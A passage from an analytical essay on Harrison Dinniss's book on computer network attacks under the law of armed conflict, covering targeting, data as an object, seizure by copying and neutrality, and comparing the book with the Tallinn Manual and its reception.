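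The duty to choose the least harmful means may also oblige a state to use code instead of explosives if it can. But many computer attacks work only once, because the victim then repairs the weakness. Greenwood thought a state could hold back scarce precision weapons for later targets, though he called this a broad reading of "feasible". Harrison Dinniss considers the case for holding back stronger when the state has definitely planned the later attack. States have no duty to acquire such weapons.

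Defenders must, as far as feasible, separate military systems from civilian ones and protect civilians from the effects of attacks, for instance by keeping backups of public data. Greenwood says that most states have done little more than express support for this duty. An attacker must count the civilian harm even when the defender has neglected the duty, because the people who depend on a shared network usually don't know that the military uses it.

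### A power grid that also feeds a hospital

Suppose two states are already at war, and one wants to black out the other's air defence headquarters for a night before an air raid. The substation that powers the headquarters also powers a hospital.

Because the war has begun, jus in bello applies whether the attacker uses bombs or code. The substation is a military objective if the headquarters depends on its power and the blackout would help the raid. If the headquarters has good generators of its own, the blackout may offer no definite military advantage. The hospital's use of the same power doesn't change the substation's status, but the hospital has special protection and the attacker may not aim at it. The substation's link to the rest of the grid doesn't make every other substation a target.

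Opening the circuit breakers remotely need not damage equipment. If the hospital's generators can last the night, the shutdown may not be an "attack" in Harrison Dinniss's sense, though it would be in Dörmann's. If patients' deaths are foreseeable, all three writers would call it an attack. Either way, the shutdown is part of an air raid, so on Harrison Dinniss's reading of Article 48 the attacker may direct it only at a military objective.

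Code that works only on this substation is discriminate, but a worm that shuts down every power company using the same equipment probably isn't. The planners then estimate the likely deaths in the hospital and the effects on water pumps and emergency telephones. They have to decide whether the total harm is excessive for one night's advantage, and the treaty gives no formula for deciding.

The attackers must also map the connections, switch the power off rather than use a bomb if both would work, and cut only the headquarters' own line if they can reach it. If the hospital's generators fail, they may have to restore the power. The law normally requires a warning when an attack may affect civilians, except where circumstances do not permit one. Here, a warning would probably let the defenders lock the attackers out. The defending state should have given the headquarters a separate power supply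 where feasible.

### Soldiers, contractors and volunteers

A lawful combatant may take part in the fighting and becomes a prisoner of war if captured. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack while doing so, and the enemy may prosecute them. The volunteers who joined the attacks on Georgian websites in 2008 could not have claimed a combatant's immunity from prosecution.

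Combatants must wear a distinctive sign and carry their arms openly, which makes little sense for someone attacking by computer from another continent. One solution would be to mark the computer instead, as navies mark ships, by launching attacks only from designated military IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. Harrison Dinniss discusses this idea and its problems in the book (pp. 145–7). The thesis compares it to "painting a bulls-eye" on the network, since a program could find such addresses within minutes. Her simpler solution is that soldiers need a uniform only where the enemy might otherwise mistake them for civilians.

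Contractors are a harder case. When Dinniss wrote the thesis, civilians staffed the whole information operations cell supporting the US Southern Command. A civilian who launches an offensive computer attack clearly takes a direct part in hostilities. Installing routine security updates does not count as direct participation, and she compares it to laying barbed wire on a beach before an invasion. Repelling an ongoing intrusion looks more like guarding a base under fire. But civilians may defend property against ordinary criminals, and a technician often can't tell at once whether the intruder is a soldier or a thief.

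Harrison Dinniss also considers Red Cross guidelines on direct participation (pp. 165–6). Under these, an act counts as direct participation if it is harmful enough, causes the harm directly, and is connected to the fighting in support of one side. That connection is hard to judge for a technician who does not know who the intruder is.

### Dams, medical records and museums

Additional Protocol I generally forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The ban extends to military objectives "in the vicinity". Harrison Dinniss would include systems close on the network, however physically distant, if disabling them could foreseeably open the floodgates. Her reading serves the rule's purpose but stretches its wording more than her method usually allows. Computer attacks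 may also make it lawful to target some of these facilities, since an attacker could disconnect a hydroelectric station from the grid without endangering the dam.

Drinking water and other objects that civilians need to survive have wider protection than ordinary civilian property. The treaty forbids armies from "render[ing] useless" such objects in order to deny people sustenance, so Schmitt's argument about non-violent shutdowns doesn't apply to them.

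Military medical databases share the protection of the medical units they serve, but only while their purpose is purely medical. Using patients' records to study the effects of a new weapon could end that protection. Medical systems should be separate from military networks, and Harrison Dinniss suggests labelling their data electronically, much as medical aircraft identify themselves by radar signal.

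The main treaty on cultural works is the 1954 Hague Convention, which covers important collections of books, archives and reproductions. It could protect recordings of a language that nobody speaks any more. It is less certain to protect a single digital reconstruction, such as the one of Queen Nefertari's tomb, if the reconstruction is not part of an important collection. Tampering with a protected file would break the convention, but Harrison Dinniss doubts that it would be a grave breach if the owner could restore the file perfectly from a backup.

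### Property that can be copied

Harrison Dinniss finds that, of all the rules she examines, those on means and methods of warfare fit computer attacks least well, in large part because of the law of property. An army may keep as booty the movable state property it captures on the battlefield. In occupied territory it may take private communications equipment, but must return it and pay compensation when peace comes.

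Deciding what counts as seizing data is harder than applying the law to property without physical form. After the Second World War, the tribunals in the *Krupp* and *I.G. Farben* trials readily applied the law to shares and property rights, which also lack physical form. For a seizure, one American legal opinion required "firm possession" of the property, with some act showing an intention to keep it. A hacker can meet that test remotely by changing a network's passwords and locking the owner out.

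A hacker who only copies files leaves the owner in possession of them. If seizure means excluding the owner, copying is not seizure. But the Allies treated copying as seizure in occupied Germany, where they microfilmed vast numbers of technical documents and left many of the originals in place. By mid-1947, five million pages were available in the United States. Harrison Dinniss discusses "seizure by copying" separately in the book (pp. 268–70). The thesis suggests that "seizure" may mean different things in the law of booty and the law of occupation. That explains the Allied practice, but not how an occupier can return information it has already read and used.

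It is similarly unclear whether copying data counts as pillage. Harrison Dinniss imagines soldiers copying sacred images from an occupied country's digital gallery and selling carpets bearing the images. She thinks a court would call this misappropriation, and cites the conviction of the industrialist Friedrich Flick, who ran a French plant without its owner's consent, even though he left it in better condition. The law on cultural property supports her view because it forbids "any form" of theft or misappropriation. But she warns that if pillage requires the owner to lose the property permanently, a soldier who copies ordinary business files, or even deletes them when backups exist, may escape liability.

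## How does the book compare with the Tallinn Manual, and how was it received?

Eight months after the book came out, its publisher issued the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013), which addresses the same questions. The manual sets out 95 rules that a group of experts had agreed on, with a commentary on each. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a military organisation in Tallinn, had invited the group in 2009, the year after Harrison Dinniss submitted her thesis.

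### One author and a committee

The Tallinn Manual follows the model of earlier manuals on naval warfare and on air and missile warfare, and like them it is not legally binding. NATO accredits the Tallinn centre but neither funds nor commands it. The manual's experts all worked in Western countries, mostly for universities or armed forces, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Russia or China would accept.

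The Tallinn Manual began from the same premise as Harrison Dinniss's book, that existing law already covers cyber operations, and both tried to state the law as it is. Harrison Dinniss argues for each conclusion, so a reader who rejects one of her steps can see what else depends on it. The Manual's experts agreed on the text of every rule by consensus, which left the hardest points to the commentary. The commentary often reports that a majority thought one thing and a minority another, with little explanation of why.

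The book and the Manual were not produced independently, so agreement between them counts for less than it otherwise would. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Manual, had examined Harrison Dinniss's thesis and commented on the text of her book, and she calls him a "supportive and encouraging mentor" in her acknowledgements. She was one of the Manual's thirteen peer reviewers, though not one of the experts who agreed the rules. Those experts did include Jann Kleffner, from the same Swedish college.

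They also differ in coverage. The Manual has rules on blockades, journalists, United Nations personnel and humanitarian aid, none of which has a heading in the book's contents. Harrison Dinniss covers property in much more detail, with about a dozen pages on its seizure and destruction, including seizure by copying, while the Manual has a single rule (90) on confiscating and requisitioning property in occupied territory.

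A second edition of the Tallinn Manual followed in 2017. Jensen (2018), who helped lead the legal discussions for the first edition, explains in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that the first edition dealt with the law of armed conflict and the second with a much broader range of cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* lists human rights, space law, the law of the sea and diplomatic law among the additions. A new group of experts wrote the peacetime rules, but according to *Tallinn Manual 2.0* the original group approved the changes to its own rules. The wartime parts, though renumbered, therefore still represent the views of the 2013 group.

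### Force and armed attack

Under Rule 11 of the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as a use of force. The commentary lists factors to consider, including six from Schmitt's 1999 article, to which the experts add the operation's military character and the state's involvement in it.

Harrison Dinniss had objected that nobody could reliably place computer attacks on such a scale. The experts partly avoid this objection by offering the factors as a guide to how states will probably react, not as a legal test. That makes the list easier to defend, but less useful to a government lawyer who has to say beforehand whether an operation is legal. Her own test, based on foreseeable physical harm, gives a clearer answer but is narrower. The experts agree that an operation that kills people or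 destroys property is force, but they do not require physical harm. A state that shut down another's banks for months might therefore be using force under the Manual, but not under her test.

Rule 13, on self-defence, also depends on scale and effects. The experts disagreed about whether an operation that causes a major stock exchange to crash would be an armed attack. Some thought that financial loss was the wrong kind of damage, while others thought that catastrophic consequences were enough. Harrison Dinniss had already taken the stricter view by excluding a banking failure.

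On two other points the experts go further than she does. They would count a series of smaller attacks together if the same attacker carried them out, the attacks were related, and their combined effect was grave enough. She said only that this theory would apply to computer attacks if it gained acceptance. The experts also count all the reasonably foreseeable results of an operation, such as illness among people who drink the water after an attack on a water purification plant. That example is hard to distinguish from changing soldiers' blood types in their medical records, which she was inclined not to treat as force.

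### Shutting things down

Rule 30 defines a cyber attack as an offensive or defensive operation that is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. This is close to Schmitt's own definition, which Harrison Dinniss shares. The experts disagreed about what counts as "damage". Most thought that a loss of function counts if someone has to replace physical parts to restore it, but they were divided on whether having to reinstall the operating system is enough. A few thought that an object that no longer works is damaged, however the attacker disabled it.

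In the power grid example from the last section, the majority would not consider opening the circuit breakers for a night an attack unless the blackout could be expected to hurt people. If the code ruined the control equipment, they would consider it an attack. The majority's rule is easy to state, but it depends on whether engineers need new parts to make the repair, and people lose electricity either way.

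The Tallinn Manual differs most sharply from Harrison Dinniss on operations that fall short of an attack. She argues from Article 48 of Additional Protocol I that armed forces may not direct any military operation against civilian objects. The Manual's commentary on Rule 31 follows Schmitt's view that the principle of distinction forbids operations against civilians only when those operations amount to attacks. Israel similarly states, in a position reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal, that only acts amounting to attacks are subject to the targeting rules.

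Another way to protect civilians is to define violence more broadly. *Humanizing the Law of Cyber Targeting*, a later doctoral thesis, argues from human dignity that "attack" should include operations that cause serious psychological or economic violence. This would cover the wartime bank shutdown that Harrison Dinniss's reading of Article 48 seems to leave out, but most states have so far not accepted such a broad meaning of "violence".

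### Is data an object?

Additional Protocol I uses the word "objects" both in its definition of a military objective and in its ban on attacking civilian property. If data is not an object, an army may delete a civilian database without breaking either rule, provided the deletion causes no other harm.

Most of the Tallinn experts concluded that data is not an object. Their commentary on Rule 38 reasons that data is intangible, so it falls outside the ordinary meaning of the word, and that the ICRC's 1987 commentary describes an object as something "visible and tangible". Mačák (2015) complains in *Military Objectives 2.0* that they never say what the ordinary meaning is. They support it only with a footnote to the general rule on interpreting treaties, which also tells lawyers to consider a word's context and the treaty's purpose. A minority of the experts did consider the purpose, and thought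 that leaving valuable civilian datasets open to deletion contradicts the protection of civilians. The majority replied that this was an argument about what the law should be.

Harrison Dinniss had already rejected this reading of the ICRC's commentary in the book (p. 184). She returned to the point in *The Nature of Objects* (*Israel Law Review*, 2015), arguing from the treaty's text and context that a military objective need not be tangible. The first attack over the internet, the Morris worm, came in 1988, a year after the ICRC's commentary, so the commentary can hardly have been written with malicious code in mind. She also mentions that American courts have treated electronic records as "tangible things" under the Patriot Act, although that shows only how flexible the word is in one country's legislation.

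In the same article she separates operational-level data, the code that makes a machine work, from content-level data, such as the text of a document. Her argument is about operational-level data, and she mostly sets content aside. She notes that the law already protects some content, such as medical records and cultural archives, and that people back up content more often than other data.

Mačák largely agrees with her but wants to count content as an object too. He reasons that data can be altered or destroyed like any other object, and that leaving content out has odd results. An enemy's weapons logs and logistics files would not be military objectives, and a stock exchange's records or a government's tax files would not be civilian objects. His argument seems stronger. Wiping operational code usually stops a machine from working, so lawyers can often treat this as a loss of function.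 The status of data matters more when an attacker erases tax records but leaves the computers running, and her distinction gives civilians little help in that case.

Mačák also disputes the majority's claim that the minority was proposing new law. He argues that a reading of an existing treaty does not become a mere proposal because states have not yet acted on it. He adds that arguments about which rules exist in international law often contain some policy anyway. One of his examples is Britain's 2013 claim, made without citing any state practice, that international law allowed humanitarian intervention in Syria. The example is awkward for him because, as he reports, many commentators criticised Britain for not citing any.

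Schmitt answered both of them in the same volume and defended the majority's reading as the more precise account of existing law. He had conceded in 2012, in a passage on "attack" that Mačák quotes, that his conclusions "may seem unsatisfactory", but maintained that anything else was a wish for different law. The broader reading also needs some threshold of harm to be practical, and the word "object" does not supply one. If every file is an object, deleting a propaganda video from a civilian server destroys a civilian object, and armies would have to treat the deletion like the bombing of a house.

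The article also asks how small a military objective can be, a question that was less pressing in the book. A computer operation can sometimes disable one component or piece of code and leave the rest of the machine alone. The makers of Flame, a spying program, apparently removed many copies of it from infected computers with a single command. Harrison Dinniss asks whether an attacker who can be this precise must define the target just as narrowly. The answer matters because much computer infrastructure is dual-use, and under the Manual's Rule 39, an object that serves both civilians and the military is a military objective. If that object is a whole server, all of it becomes a target, but if it is one program on the server, the rest stays civilian and the attacker has to count any damage to it as civilian damage.

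### What states and the Red Cross have said since

The 2017 edition kept the majority's position on data, now under Rule 100. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, the ICRC's phrase influenced the experts' deliberations but did not decide the matter. The same page cites both Harrison Dinniss and Mačák for the opposing view.

States are divided too. France's 2019 position, which CCDCOE also reproduces, accepts that data can be a military objective if it contributes to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. France also applies the principle of distinction to civilian content such as bank and medical data, so its position is closer to Mačák's than to Harrison Dinniss's. Israel, by contrast, said in 2020 that only tangible things are objects, though it would still call an operation against data an attack if it could be expected to cause physical harm. CCDCOE's *Scenario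 12*, a legal advisers' exercise on operations against data, sets out both approaches and treats the law as unsettled.

The ICRC has moved away from the phrase in its own commentary. In a 2019 position paper, it said that an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack even if it causes no physical damage. It also said that allowing essential civilian data to be deleted freely was hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law. The first view is Dörmann's earlier position, and the second is close to Harrison Dinniss's conclusion. The ICRC's opinion carries weight, but states make the law, and those that conduct the most cyber operations have an interest in keeping the definition of an attack narrow.

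Schmitt is also directing a third edition of the Manual. The CCDCOE invited outside contributions to it in 2021 so that it would reflect "all reasonable views". In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced in *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) that its two scholars had contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes, presumably for that edition.

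### The missing law of neutrality

Harrison Dinniss says in her 2008 thesis that she leaves out neutrality, and the book's table of contents and index have no entries on it. The closest heading is for a three-page section on territory in chapter 4.

The main treaty for land warfare, Hague Convention V of 1907, makes neutral territory inviolable and forbids the warring states to move troops or munitions across it. The neutral state must not allow this, but it need not stop them from using its telegraph and telephone cables, as long as it treats both sides alike.

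This is hard to apply to computer attacks because the attacker often doesn't choose the route. The internet can split a message into pieces and send them by different paths, so an attack may pass through several neutral countries without anyone intending it. The experts disagreed about whether malicious code in a neutral country's cables is more like a telegram, which the convention lets through, or a shipment of munitions, which it prohibits.

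The Manual has a short chapter of five rules on neutrality. Rules 91 and 92 forbid the warring states to direct hostile cyber operations against a neutral's infrastructure or to conduct them from its territory. Under Rule 93, the neutral state may not knowingly let them use infrastructure on its territory, or under its exclusive control, for such operations. If the neutral state fails to stop these operations, Rule 94 allows the injured side to take the steps necessary to counter them, including cyber operations of its own. Under Rule 95, a state may not use neutrality to justify defying binding Security Council measures. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) divides the subject more finely. It lists neutral duties including staying out of the conflict, preventing misuse of one's territory, and impartiality, and it deals separately with operations against, from and through a neutral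 state.

The omission of neutrality law matters for the book's own argument. Harrison Dinniss would in principle let the victim of an armed attack bomb the computers attacking it, but whether the victim may strike a hijacked server in a neutral state depends partly on the law of neutrality. A milder case arose in August 2008, when a private company in Atlanta began hosting Georgian government websites during the war with Russia, apparently without asking the US government. The book's rules on force and targeting are not enough to determine whether the United States was obliged to do anything about it.

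### Reception

A trade-press notice in July 2012 listed Harrison Dinniss's book at £65 and introduced its subject as the "murkier side of the information revolution". The notice is more description than judgment, so other lawyers' treatment of her arguments is better evidence of how they regard the book.

Scholars have mostly taken up particular points from the book, as Green did with the meaning of "force" and Mačák with data. The CCDCOE's guidance cites Harrison Dinniss's 2015 article on data rather than the book, even though the book had made the article's central point three years earlier.

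Military lawyers also listened to her. In a Dutch lecture on how armed forces select targets for cyber operations, Ducheine and Terry Gill said that she and a colleague would speak next, on data as an object and its protection under the laws of war or other regimes such as intellectual property. Gill had been one of the legal experts who worked on the 2013 Manual, a majority of whom had decided that data was not an object.
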